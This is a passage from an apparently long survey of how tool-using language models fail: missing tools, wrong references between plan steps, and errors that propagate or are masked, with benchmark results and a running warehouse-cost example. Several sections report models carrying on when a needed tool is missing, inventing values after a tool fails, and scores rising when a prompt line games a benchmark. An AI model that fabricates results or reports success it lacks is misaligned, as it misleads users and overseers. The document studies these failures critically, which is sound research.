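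*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025), an early study of missing tools, introduced the FAIL-TaLMs benchmark. It has 1,749 queries and 906 real tools, and 575 of the queries need a tool that is missing. The researchers asked each model whether it had the right tools and counted "no" or "I don't know" as correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct 70% of the time and GPT-4o 6%.

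Yet the two models solved almost the same share of these tasks, 25% and 28%. This isn't surprising, because the graders judged only whether the response solved the user's query, so an honest refusal scores no higher than an invented answer.

Treviño and colleagues also let the models ask a person for help. When the query lacked a detail, this raised Claude's success rate from 31% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 36% to 61%. When a tool was missing, success barely changed, even for simple tools that a person could easily replace. This was partly because the models seldom asked. For tools that a person couldn't easily replace, Claude recognised that the tool was missing in 85% of cases but asked for help in only 27%.

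Newer models still often carry on when a tool they need is missing. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected tasks that three strong models could complete, then removed the tools that all the successful runs had used. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible, and human checkers agreed in 94% of a sample of 283. Each model was instructed to judge first whether the task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't.

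GPT-5.5 nevertheless continued in 23.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Results were worst on tasks from τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99.1% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that dividing the work between a planner and a separate executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. However, a model that always stopped would get a perfect score on this measure, so it's important to also test tasks that can be completed.

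In its missing-function category, the BFCL benchmark withholds a tool during one turn of a conversation and supplies it in the next. On the first of these turns, the model should point out the problem or ask about it instead of calling a tool. But Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scoring program skips that turn because the reference plan has no calls to compare with, so the model isn't penalized for guessing on that turn or rewarded for asking.

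Liu and Han paired each incomplete request with a complete version. The incomplete request lacks a function in 116 of the 223 pairs and a detail in the rest. Their score is the average of two rates: how often a model attempts an action that changes something when it has what it needs, and how often it doesn't attempt one when something is missing. A model that always acts scores 50%, as does one that never acts.

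GPT-5.4 ranked first of seven models with 80.7%, but sixth by the official score on the same incomplete requests, with 32.7%. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest official score, 58.7%, but acted anyway in 43.5% of the turns where something was missing. The top six models were all between 75.8% and 80.7%, so their exact order is uncertain. Another experiment shows the problem with the official score more clearly. Adding one line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in how well it decided when to act.

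This makes improvements in the missing-function category hard to interpret. *PROOF-Gen* (2026), which presents a method for producing training data, reports that training raised one small model's score in this category from 0% to 15.6% and another's from 11.7% to 31.7%. The models may have learned to recognise a missing tool, or they may just as well have improved at the other turns. The scores are also noisy. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) found that between 22 and 147 of BFCL's 800 multi-turn verdicts changed when the same open model ran twice under equivalent conditions, though some of these changes will cancel out in the total.

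A tool can also be present but return nothing usable, and the model may then report the failure or make up a value. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), existing tests of tool use don't separate these two responses, since neither contains the requested value. Of the prompts the paper compared for preventing made-up values, the ones that worked named something the model could do instead of answering. In the warehouse plan, the prompt could tell the model to reply "order count unavailable" whenever `order_count` returns nothing.

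## Wrong references between steps

A plan that uses the right tools for the right sub-problems still fails if a step takes its input from the wrong place. In the warehouse plan, the last step should be `subtract($6,$3)`, which subtracts North's 7.00 per order from South's 9.00. The table shows six ways a reference can go wrong.

Three rows need an extra assumption. In the fourth row, `order_count` returns two fields, orders placed and orders shipped, and South had 12,500 placed but only 10,000 shipped. In the fifth, the model counts South's orders again after some late ones arrive and gets 11,250, so the correct gap is now 1.00. In the last, the model has a `lowest` tool that takes a list of numbers.

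| What is wrong | Faulty call | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The step doesn't exist | `subtract($8,$3)` | Cannot run |
| The step hasn't run yet | `divide($1,$5)` as step `$3` | Cannot run until `$5` has a result |
| Wrong step | `subtract($5,$3)` | Silent: returns 9,993 |
| Wrong field | `divide($4,$5.placed)` | Silent: South's cost per order becomes 7.20 and the gap 0.20 |
| Out-of-date value | `divide($4,$5)` with the first count | Silent: the gap is 2.00 instead of 1.00 |
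| Single value where the tool needs a list | `lowest($3)` | Usually an error message |

With the second error, an executor that runs steps strictly in the written order will stop at `$3`. An executor that starts each call as soon as its inputs are ready will instead wait for `$5`, divide North's costs by South's orders, and return 8.40 with no error message.

Girhepuje, Sajeev and colleagues (2024) found in *RE-GAINS & EnChAnT* that models sometimes put list brackets around a reference that didn't need them, or left them out where the tool expected a list. Their software could correct this because it recorded which tools' outputs fit which inputs, and whether they had to go inside a list. This corrects only the form of the reference. For example, it would turn `lowest($3)` into `lowest([$3])`, which runs but still leaves South out.

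If `$4` returned the costs of a similarly named warehouse, the reference would be right and only the intermediate result wrong.

### One wrong digit

`subtract($8,$3)` and `subtract($5,$3)` each differ from the correct call by one digit. The first does less harm because the executor has no result for step 8, so the run stops. For the second, the executor fills in 10,000 and 7.00, and the calculator correctly returns 9,993. The model could then report that North was cheaper by 9,993 per order.

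A person who had seen the two costs per order would immediately reject that answer, but the schema allows the call because `subtract` accepts any two numbers. A stricter schema with separate types for amounts of money and numbers of orders would rule out this call. It would still allow `divide($4,$2)`, which divides South's costs by North's orders, because both order counts have the same type.

*GNNVerifier* (2026), which presents a system for checking plans, likewise distinguishes links between steps with mismatched types from links whose types match but which don't do what the user asked. Software can find the first kind before any step runs. It can also catch some errors of the second kind if each step has to list its dependencies separately, as in the plan format of *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026). A `$5` in the call would then contradict a list that names step 6.

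Identifiers are safer than numbers in this respect. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to delete a contact and passes the phone number where the tool expects the contact's identifier. Both are text, so the types match, but no contact has that identifier and the tool rejects the call. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. If it had passed another contact's identifier, it would have deleted the wrong contact.

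### FuncBenchGen: tasks with a hidden dependency graph

The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that long plans often fail because the model builds the wrong dependency graph, not just because it picks a wrong tool. In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) used FuncBenchGen, a program that generates artificial tasks, to test how well models build these graphs.

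In one task, the model must find the value of `bujxye`, given that the variable `mfmjsy` is 731. It receives a list of functions with invented names but not the graph that connects them. According to its description, for example, `func_yep` takes `mfmjsy` and produces a value of "type_beo with subtype_dej". The model then has to find the function that takes an input of that type and subtype, and repeat the process until it reaches `bujxye`. Maekawa and colleagues linked functions by type because the tasks were too easy when one function's output had the same name as the next one's input. The program invents new functions for every test, so no model can have seen the tasks in training.

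The model makes one or more calls, sees the results and then chooses the next calls. It copies values into its calls instead of writing markers such as `$3`. All values are three-digit numbers. A function returns the right number if every input is right. Otherwise, it returns a random wrong number, so a wrong reference never produces an error message.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models on tasks with 5, 10 or 20 required calls and up to 40 distractors, functions the task doesn't need. The models could make at most twice the necessary number of calls. The table shows how often four of the models reached the right final value.

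| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Distractors don't explain the steep fall. On tasks without distractors, GPT-5's success rate still fell from 80.0% to 28.9% and then to 14.0%, although each figure comes from 50 tasks or fewer.

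GPT-5 did much worse on deeper tasks. With ten required calls, it succeeded on nearly 90% of tasks with a depth of two, where nine functions need only the starting values and the tenth combines their results. At depths of five to nine, it succeeded on less than 30%. (Depth here is the number of steps in the longest chain. Maekawa and colleagues count the arrows between steps, so their figures are one lower.) GPT-5 could evidently copy nine values into one call without much trouble, so the hard part seems to be working out which values it must compute first.

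GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did slightly better again at the greatest depths, where the functions form a single chain or something close to one. With few branches, there are fewer values to confuse at each step.

Distractors that could take a required function's output as input were the most harmful. When these were the only distractors, GPT-5 succeeded on 62.5% of five-call tasks, compared with 72.5% across all settings. Distractors with unrelated types were less harmful, and GPT-5 did better with them than with no distractors. As with similar tools, the plausibility of the distractors seems to matter more than their number.

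### Calls made too early

Maekawa and colleagues also classified every faulty call. GPT-5 made 6,054 of them, of which 79.6% needed a value that it had not yet computed and 20.4% used an incorrect value for a variable that already had one. It never called a nonexistent function or gave the wrong number of arguments. Uncomputed values accounted for 66.8% to 81.3% of the other models' faulty calls.

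In one failed run, GPT-5 skipped several required functions and called the final function anyway, using the results of unrelated functions in place of the missing ones. If it had written markers for the executor to replace with results, the executor would have found no results for the skipped functions and stopped. Because GPT-5 copied the values itself, it could substitute other numbers, and the call ran.

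In another run, GPT-5 called `func_nss` with two correct values and one from the wrong step, a distractor named `func_pbb`. The third value should have come from `func_hoj`, which GPT-5 had called successfully four calls earlier.

These percentages describe faulty calls, not failed runs, so a run that goes wrong early can contribute many of them. A call with both faults counted only as using a value not yet known. Some of the incorrect values probably resulted from earlier mistakes, since a function with a wrong input returned a wrong number for later calls to use. A low number of faulty calls isn't always a good sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 235, mainly because it stopped after about one call in the runs it failed.

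### Restating the known values

Maekawa and colleagues reduced these failures by making each function return a list of all the values found so far along with its own result. In the warehouse plan, `order_count(South)` would return 10,000 as well as North's total cost, order count and cost per order, and South's total cost.

On five-call tasks with the most harmful kind of distractor, this list of values raised GPT-5's success from 62.5% to 81.3% (from 50 to 65 of 80 tasks), halving its failures. The list gave the model no new information and included any wrong values it had obtained through faulty calls. Many failures therefore seem to come from losing track of values rather than misunderstanding how the functions fit together. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, however, gained little or did slightly worse with the list.

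### Later models

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these success rates probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Rezaeian and colleagues report newer but less specific figures for GPT-5.4. They replayed each run to find the first call that could not be carried out. One possible cause was a dependency failure, in which a value from an earlier step was missing, out of date or of the wrong type.

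When GPT-5.4 chose its calls one at a time, every call could be carried out in 69% of 200 runs on BFCL and 74% of 200 runs on ToolSandbox, whose tools change stored data such as contacts. On 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, the figure was 95%. Rezaeian and colleagues don't divide the failures by cause, so a dependency failure was the first fault in at most 31% of runs on BFCL, 26% on ToolSandbox and 5% on τ³-bench. These limits don't include silent errors, because a call such as `subtract($5,$3)` can run even when its references are wrong.

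### Fewer errors with real travel tools

*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a smaller model, suggests that references aren't always the main difficulty. The study tested Qwen3-8B on ComplexFuncBench, a set of 1,000 travel requests that take 3.26 steps on average and use tools to search for hotels, flights, hire cars, attractions and taxis. It compared the original model with one trained to imitate correct examples and one trained by reinforcement, in which the model tried tasks and received a score. The table shows how often each got a value wrong after choosing the right function.

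| Version of Qwen3-8B | Values from the question | Values from earlier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7% | 7.9% |
| Trained by imitation | 15.8% | 4.9% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 12.7% | 5.6% |

Both kinds of training reduced errors on values from earlier calls, while imitation made the model slightly worse at taking values from the question.

Some reference errors remained. One user asked for hire cars at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport and the supplier's ratings for the top result. The ratings tool needs two values from the search result, `vehicle_id` and `search_key`. The original model searched correctly but didn't pass the `search_key` to the ratings tool. A version trained on the test requests themselves passed both values.

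For reinforcement training, Cheng, Liu and colleagues stored more than 100,000 real responses from Booking.com's tools, so that the same call always gave the same result. Half of the score depended on whether individual calls were correct and ran successfully. The other half depended on their order:

order score = required steps called after everything they depend on ÷ all required steps

The order score depended only on function names. In the warehouse plan, `divide($4,$2)` would have earned full marks because it comes after both counts, even though it uses the wrong count.

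To see what each half contributed, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same 100 requests. They measured the share of turns (one or more calls made together) that the model completed before its first mistake. The untrained model completed 37.5%. Training with the order score alone left this figure unchanged, while training with both halves raised it to 52.1%. With the order score alone, the model learned to make calls that ran but often had the wrong values. About 90% of its calls ran during training, but only about 52% matched the correct call.

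The gains were smaller on unfamiliar requests. After reinforcement training on separate, synthetic requests, the share of completed turns on the full benchmark rose only from 34.4% to 36.4%.

### Why the two studies differ

FuncBenchGen suggests that wrong references are the main problem, while Cheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that they aren't. The results are compatible because the tests differ in several ways.

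| | FuncBenchGen | Travel study |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Invented | Meaningful, such as `search_key` |
| Required calls | 5, 10 or 20 | 3.26 on average |
| Values in the question | Stated under the argument's exact name | In ordinary language |
| Result of a wrong input | A random number | Usually an error message |
| What the percentages measure | Types of fault among faulty calls | Errors when the function is right |

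The last row matters most for interpreting the numbers. The 79.6% for GPT-5 is a share of its faulty calls, so it doesn't show how often the model got a reference wrong. FuncBenchGen also gives models little opportunity to make other kinds of mistakes. For example, if the question gives `mfmjsy` as 731 and the function has an argument called `mfmjsy`, the model is unlikely to take the wrong value from the question.

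The travel requests are harder in that respect because the model has to turn ordinary language into the form the tool expects. In one case, it searched for "Tokyo anime", but the tool needed "Anime, Tokyo", so the search failed.

Passing values between the travel tools is probably easier because the names show where each value belongs. A `search_key` in one result goes into the `search_key` argument of the next call, and it's a long code that looks nothing like a date or a price. Maekawa and colleagues observed that matching names made their tasks too easy, which supports this explanation. Tool designers might therefore take the simple precaution of giving each output the same name as the argument that takes it.

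*CostBench* (2025), a test of travel planning, adds supporting evidence from GPT-5. The model gave the right answer on 92.1% of tasks of length five and 91.6% of tasks of length eight, and at most 1.8% of its calls were invalid. The tasks follow a fairly simple sequence, so the meaningful names may not fully explain these results.

The travel study probably also misses some reference errors. Qwen3-8B often stopped before finishing a request, so the study couldn't count wrong values in the calls the model never made. Those calls come late in the plan, where calls most often use values from earlier calls. In FuncBenchGen, by contrast, a call with a wrong input still returns a plausible number, so a model can continue and make more faulty calls, which are also counted.

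Qwen3-8B did better on requests that formed a single chain than on those that split into branches. GPT-5 also did slightly better when FuncBenchGen's functions formed a chain.

### References corrected by further computation

More computation before each call seems to reduce these errors. Maekawa and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on five-call tasks. It succeeded on more than half of them when there were no distractors, but on less than 20% in every other setting.

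*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) studies a different way to add computation. A looped language model runs its input through the same layers several times before it produces each word or part of a word. This lets researchers vary the amount of computation without changing the model.

In one of their examples, from the NESTFUL benchmark, the user wants to turn the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into text and then replace the spaces with underscores. The table shows what Ouro-1.4B, a small looped model, wrote after different numbers of passes.

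| Passes | First call | Input to the second call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `add_and_normalize`, which doesn't exist | No second call |
| 2 | `string_to_list`, which doesn't exist | `$var1.result$`, a field that doesn't exist |
| 3 or 4 | `integer_list_to_string`, correct | `$var1.output_0$`, correct |

After two passes, the model referred to the right step but guessed the field's name. A second example shows the same correction. After two passes, the model put two calls in the wrong order and added a third, unavailable call that referred to a `result` field. After three passes, the order and field were right and the extra call was gone. In both examples, other mistakes disappeared at the same time, so neither shows that extra passes correct references in particular. Popescu and colleagues don't claim that their examples are typical.

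Their broader results, on 500 NESTFUL tasks, are similar. Looped models generally reached the right final answer more often as the number of passes increased. The models were otherwise unchanged, so training can't explain the improvement.

Even so, arguments remained much harder than function names. On the full benchmark, the larger Ouro-2.6B scored 0.92 out of 1 for choosing functions and 0.68 for filling in arguments, and it got the final answer right on 37.1% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, which isn't looped, scored 0.98 for functions and 0.77 for arguments, and got 34.5% of final answers right. NESTFUL's arguments include both references and values from the question, so these scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from references.

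## Wrong intermediate results passed forward

A wrong intermediate result can affect every step that depends on it. Suppose that `order_count(South)` returns 10,500 in the warehouse plan instead of 10,000.

| Step | Correct result | Result after the wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| `$5`: `order_count(South)` | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| `$6`: `divide($4,$5)` | 9.00 | 8.57 |
| `$7`: `subtract($6,$3)` | 2.00 | 1.57 |

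The wrong count at `$5` is a fresh error, meaning it starts at that step. The wrong values at `$6` and `$7` are inherited through propagation, in which a later step goes wrong because it received a wrong intermediate result. A step can also add a fresh error to an inherited one. For example, if the model copied 8.57 into the last call as 8.75, the gap would become 1.75.

Masking is the opposite outcome, in which a wrong intermediate result leaves the final answer unchanged. The warehouse run shows both outcomes, since it still identifies North as the cheaper warehouse but gets the amount wrong.

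### What masks an error

Whether an error reaches the answer depends mostly on the operations that follow it. North stays cheaper as long as South's cost per order is above 7.00, so any count of South's orders up to 12,857 gives the right warehouse. But any wrong count makes the gap between the two costs wrong. Comparisons, maximums and rounding can still give the right result from a wrong number, while sums and differences usually pass the error on.

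Some operations also make an error proportionally larger. The count is 5% too high, which makes South's cost per order about 5% too low. Subtracting 7.00 from that cost to get the gap leaves the same absolute error in a much smaller number, so the gap is 21% too low.

Two errors can cancel out. If `total_cost(South)` were also 5% too high, at 94,500, then `$6` would be 9.00 again and the whole answer would be right. This could easily happen if both tools included the same late orders by mistake.

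### Comparing clean and own histories

If a model gets the fifth step of a plan right in only 40% of runs, the step may be hard, or earlier errors may have spoiled its inputs. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing each step in two ways. Clean-history accuracy, *p*, is the share of steps the model does correctly when the researchers supply correct versions of all earlier steps. Own-history accuracy, *g*, is the share it does correctly when it continues from its own earlier steps. The loss from propagation is then:

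*L* = 1 − *g* ÷ *p*

For example, a model with a clean-history accuracy of 80% and an own-history accuracy of 60% has a loss of 0.25. It fails a quarter of the steps that it would have got right without its own earlier mistakes.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured this loss in August 2026 for five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each task was a chain of up to eight calls. A tool took a whole number, did arithmetic on it with constants hidden from the model, and returned a new number. The model had to copy that number into its next call and choose the next tool by whether the number was even or odd. A wrong choice therefore produced a wrong number, which could change the correct tool for the next step.

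The table shows the results for the two weakest models, averaged over all the steps in chains of each depth.

| Depth | Llama 3.1 8B: *p* | *g* | *L* | ALLaM 2 7B: *p* | *g* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 0.15 | 38.3% | 35.0% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 0.39 | 42.7% | 20.8% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 0.69 | 47.5% | 15.0% | 0.68 |
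| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 0.68 | – | – | – |

The loss at depth one is zero because a single call has no history. Llama's accuracy with a clean history fell only moderately as the chains grew, so longer histories explain only a small part of the sharp drop in its accuracy with its own history.

The stronger models had almost no loss. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps, and gpt-oss-120b made only one fresh error. Llama 3.3 70B had a loss of 0.19 at depth six, but this estimate comes from 12 tasks and has a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.35. These results mainly show that the tasks were easy for the stronger models. A model that makes no errors has no wrong values to pass forward, so its low loss doesn't show how it would perform after receiving one.

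The weakest models are also imperfect evidence. ALLaM tended to apply the even-or-odd rule backwards, so it wasn't really doing the task. All 389 errors that the models made from clean histories were wrong choices of tool, never miscopied numbers, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans in which copying or working out the arguments is the hard part.

The loss also depends on where in the chain a model makes its mistakes, so two models with the same accuracy per call can have quite different losses. At depth four, six of Llama 3.3 70B's seven errors came at the last step, where they could not affect later steps. The model's errors did not seem to propagate until Noorain and colleagues tested it on longer chains.

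### Why a fixed reference hides recovery

Both accuracies in the table come from comparing each call with a fixed reference, the sequence of calls and values in a perfect run. Noorain and colleagues' main finding is that this comparison cannot show whether a model recovers from an error.

In the warehouse plan, for example, a model that has the wrong count of 10,500 should still divide 90,000 by it at `$6`, which gives 8.57. The reference value is 9.00, so the step is scored as wrong. A model that divided by the wrong warehouse's orders at this step would get the same score.

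In Noorain and colleagues' tasks, the correct values depended on hidden constants, so a model that had made one error could match the reference again only by chance, with odds of about 1 in 100,000. As expected, none of the 869 steps that followed an error scored as correct. This result therefore can't distinguish a model that corrected itself 20% of the time from one that never did.

The scoring rule also determines how harmful an earlier error appears to be. Noorain and colleagues define its severity as:

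severity = 1 − accuracy after an error ÷ accuracy before any error

With no correct steps after an error, severity has to be exactly 1. However, a standard statistical model fitted to the data returned 0.92 and 0.73 for the two weakest language models and passed every technical check. A researcher who trusted those estimates would have concluded that the language models sometimes coped with wrong values, although the data contained no information about this.

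The loss *L* has a related weakness. If no model can return to the reference, a step counts as correct only when every earlier step was correct. *L* is then just the chance that at least one earlier step went wrong, which can be calculated from the clean-history accuracies.

The remedy is to score each step from the value the model holds, so that a call counts as correct if it continues properly from that value, even if the value is wrong. Noorain and colleagues had stored the models' responses, so they could rescore them without rerunning anything. Severity fell from 1 to 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.32 for ALLaM. These figures are comparable with the severity of 1, not with the losses of 0.69 and 0.68. After an error, Llama was therefore still about 85% as likely as before to do the next step properly. Most of the apparent damage came from reasonable steps that started from a wrong number.

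Some loss of skill seems to remain, possibly because the history contains the models' own errors. The ranges are wide (0.02 to 0.27 for Llama and 0.07 to 0.50 for ALLaM). The models only had to copy a number from the previous turn to get an argument right, so harder arguments could give a different result.

Noorain and colleagues expect the same problem in other benchmarks that use a fixed reference, but they haven't tested this. The problem should be less severe where a model can find the correct value again. In the warehouse plan, a model that rechecked 10,500 could count South's orders again, get 10,000 and return to the reference.

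When steps are scored from the value held, a high score no longer means that the answer is right. In the warehouse run, `$6` and `$7` would both get full marks even though the manager received the wrong amount. It makes sense to report both how often plans succeed and how well the model handles each step.

### Inserting an error on purpose

Researchers can also measure propagation by inserting an error into a run and comparing the result with a normal run of the same task. Gurram (2026) did this in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, and simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. After the model wrote its first call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one. For example, it changed London to Manchester, and the model received Manchester's weather and continued the task.

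Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the inserted error raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. These figures include many runs in which the model called no tool or wrote only invalid calls, so the error had no way to spread. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and all its calls were valid, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models did 277 of these tasks correctly without the error, and got 186 (67%) of those wrong with it.

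The other 33% does not count as masking, because Gurram's scoring program required both a right answer and a call with the right argument. An answer that happened to be right despite the wrong city would have failed.

A model can look robust in such a test just because it rarely calls tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%, because it called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. It mostly answered straight away, often with an invented result.

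The scoring method matters here too. When three language models judged the same 1,085 pairs, the inserted error seemed to raise the error rate by only 2.5 percentage points. The judges saw task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without the correct values. They marked most answers wrong with or without the inserted error, so they missed most of its effect.

*SSCBench* (2026) raises another problem with inserted errors. Two runs can contain the same error and end the same way, even though later tool calls returned evidence contradicting it in only one of them. Failing to recover is a weakness of the model only if the model could have found out that the value was wrong.

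### A right start that drifts and a wrong start that spreads

An assistant can use the wrong identifier in two ways, which need different remedies. Suppose it has to open the customer account "Northwind Global", add a note, change the renewal date and email the account's owner, Dana. The database also contains Northwind Labs, whose owner is Sam. The assistant may start with the right account and later switch to Northwind Labs, perhaps because the later instructions say only "it" or "that account". Or it may open Northwind Labs at the start, and then change the wrong account and email Sam. This second run looks consistent throughout, because Sam owns the account that the assistant opened.

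In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) use "drift" for an agent starting with the right record and later switching to a wrong one, and "propagation" for an agent starting with the wrong record and carrying it forward. In July 2026 they tested eight models, from Amazon's small Nova Micro to Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 invented office workflows. They measured drift and propagation on separate sets of runs, split by whether the starting record was right, so that a safeguard's effect on one couldn't hide its effect on the other.

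When the models chose the records themselves, they drifted to the wrong record in 18% of the workflows they had started correctly. In workflows with at least three scored actions, the share of actions on the wrong record rose from 3% for the first two actions to 28% for the third. Locking every later step to the record chosen at the start eliminated this drift.

Babu and Indukuri then inserted a false line into the history, saying that the model had already identified a record and naming the wrong one. They excluded 40 deliberately ambiguous workflows and ran the other 160 on each of the eight models, for 1,280 runs per safeguard. In two of the safeguards, a language model reread the original request before each action and worked out again which record the request referred to. A perfect checker, which knew the correct record, served as a comparison.

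| Safeguard | Actions on the wrong record | Needless questions | Successful workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Lock on the first record | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0.0% |
| Same model checks the record | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Nova Micro checks the record | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |
| Perfect checker | 180 | 2,400 | 18.8% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions. Without it, the models often ignored the inserted line or asked a question. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong actions rose from 52 to 442 with the lock. The effect was greatest in workflows like the Northwind example, where a later step depends on a fact about the chosen record. Wrong actions there rose from 61 to 1,011.

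A lock on a wrong record produces wrong actions almost by definition, as Babu and Indukuri partly acknowledge. The experiment also can't show whether a lock does more harm than good in practice, because it forced every first choice to be wrong. When the models chose for themselves, their first choice was usually right, and the lock kept the share of wrong actions below 9% throughout. Whether to use a lock depends on how often the first choice is wrong and how much damage a wrong action does.

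Checking the record again removed 79% of the wrong actions, even with a small, cheap model. But it didn't lead to more successful workflows, because the models asked many more needless questions. This might be a good trade when the action is cancelling a meeting or emailing a customer. Some of the questions may not have been needless, because the history contradicted the request, and Babu and Indukuri concede that asking can be reasonable in that situation.

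Every step in a written plan that contains a reference such as `$5` gets the same stored value, so the plan can't switch to a different value partway through. If the stored value is wrong, all of those steps receive it.

### Missing values and inherited errors

A model can also produce a wrong intermediate result because it no longer has a value it needs. A long run may not fit in the model's context window, so the software drops or summarises older results. If a later step needs a value that was lost and the model answers anyway, it produces a wrong result that further steps can use.

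*Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of wrong step. In a computation error, the model has all the correct inputs but gets the step wrong. In a direct miss, a result it needs is unavailable. In an inherited error, which the paper calls a cascade error, the model reuses a wrong earlier result.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 on tasks with 64 steps. In the sum task, each step added a new number to earlier results, normally two of the previous 16. The maximum task was similar, but the model had to find the largest number instead of the sum. In the recall task, the model alternately stored a number and recalled an earlier one, so no answer depended on another. They varied how many of the latest results the model could see.

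| Results visible | Recall | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 87.5% | 83.6% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 77.3% | 77.0% | 16.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 57.0% | 8.9% |

When all the necessary results were visible, the models made no mistakes in any of the three tasks. The differences further down the table come largely from how a wrong or missing value affects each task. In the recall task, an error affects only one step. In the maximum task, a missing number often has no effect because another number is larger. In the sum task, every error carries forward into later sums. With eight results visible, direct misses alone would have left about 36% of the sums correct, but only 16.1% were.

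In one run of the sum task with 12 results visible, the model got the first 13 steps right. Step 14 depended on a result the model could no longer see, and its answer was wrong. The full run had 19 direct misses, 26 inherited errors and no computation errors, so more than half of the wrong steps were correct additions of wrong numbers.

Mehrotra and colleagues identify inherited errors much as Noorain and colleagues did, by checking each answer against the model's own earlier answers. In another test of the sum task, the software kept only the 16 results the model had used most recently, so it sometimes discarded one the model still needed. Only 41.0% of answers were correct, although 78.8% were correct given the model's own earlier answers. Restoring the missing results raised accuracy to 93.4%. Adding irrelevant values instead raised it only to 44.4%, so the improvement didn't come from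 the extra text.

These results are useful because the models are much stronger than the ones most affected in Noorain and colleagues' experiment. Their skill at the individual steps did not keep errors from spreading, because once a wrong number had entered a chain of sums, they added it correctly and passed on the result. However, the tasks are artificial and gave the models little opportunity to detect an implausible number.

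### Masking and propagation in ordinary runs

In tasks closer to real use, many correct answers come from runs with errors in them. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which used questions from three datasets that require several searches, 40.3% of correct answers came from runs with at least one flawed intermediate step. Using a step-scoring model to choose between possible next steps reduced this share to 26.8% and raised correct answers from 447 to 474. A flawed step may have been harmless, such as a useless search whose results the model ignored, so not all of these runs involve a wrong value that later steps used.

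The distinction between unused and masked errors matters in models' written reasoning. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced which statements each final answer depended on. Of the wrong steps written by reasoning models, 79.6% played no part in the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to a correct one. About three in ten of the wrong steps that models used therefore still led to a correct answer.

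Plans made of tool calls probably mask a smaller share of errors, because they contain fewer abandoned attempts. In the warehouse plan, the answer depends on all seven steps.

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 runs by multi-agent systems. At least one local error that did not decide the outcome by itself occurred in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. The agents repaired or worked around 72.2% of the nontrivial errors and carried 27.8% forward. The repair rate is high partly because the definition excludes errors that ruined a run on their own. The successful runs contained 225 of the counted errors, and the agents carried 51 of those forward unrepaired. These 51 are the closest to masking, because the runs succeeded anyway.

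An error that ruins a run often starts long before it is visible in the output. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by LLM agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came after a further 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or tool result contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

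## How errors add up as plans get longer

A longer plan has more steps that can go wrong. The standard way to estimate the effect is to assume that each step succeeds with the same probability, *p*, and that a plan of *n* steps succeeds only if every step does:

chance of success = *p*ⁿ

If each step is right 95% of the time, for example, the seven-step warehouse plan succeeds about 70% of the time. Setting *p*ⁿ to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the length at which a plan is as likely to fail as to succeed:

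half-success length = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

| Success per step | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 12% | less than 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 70% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
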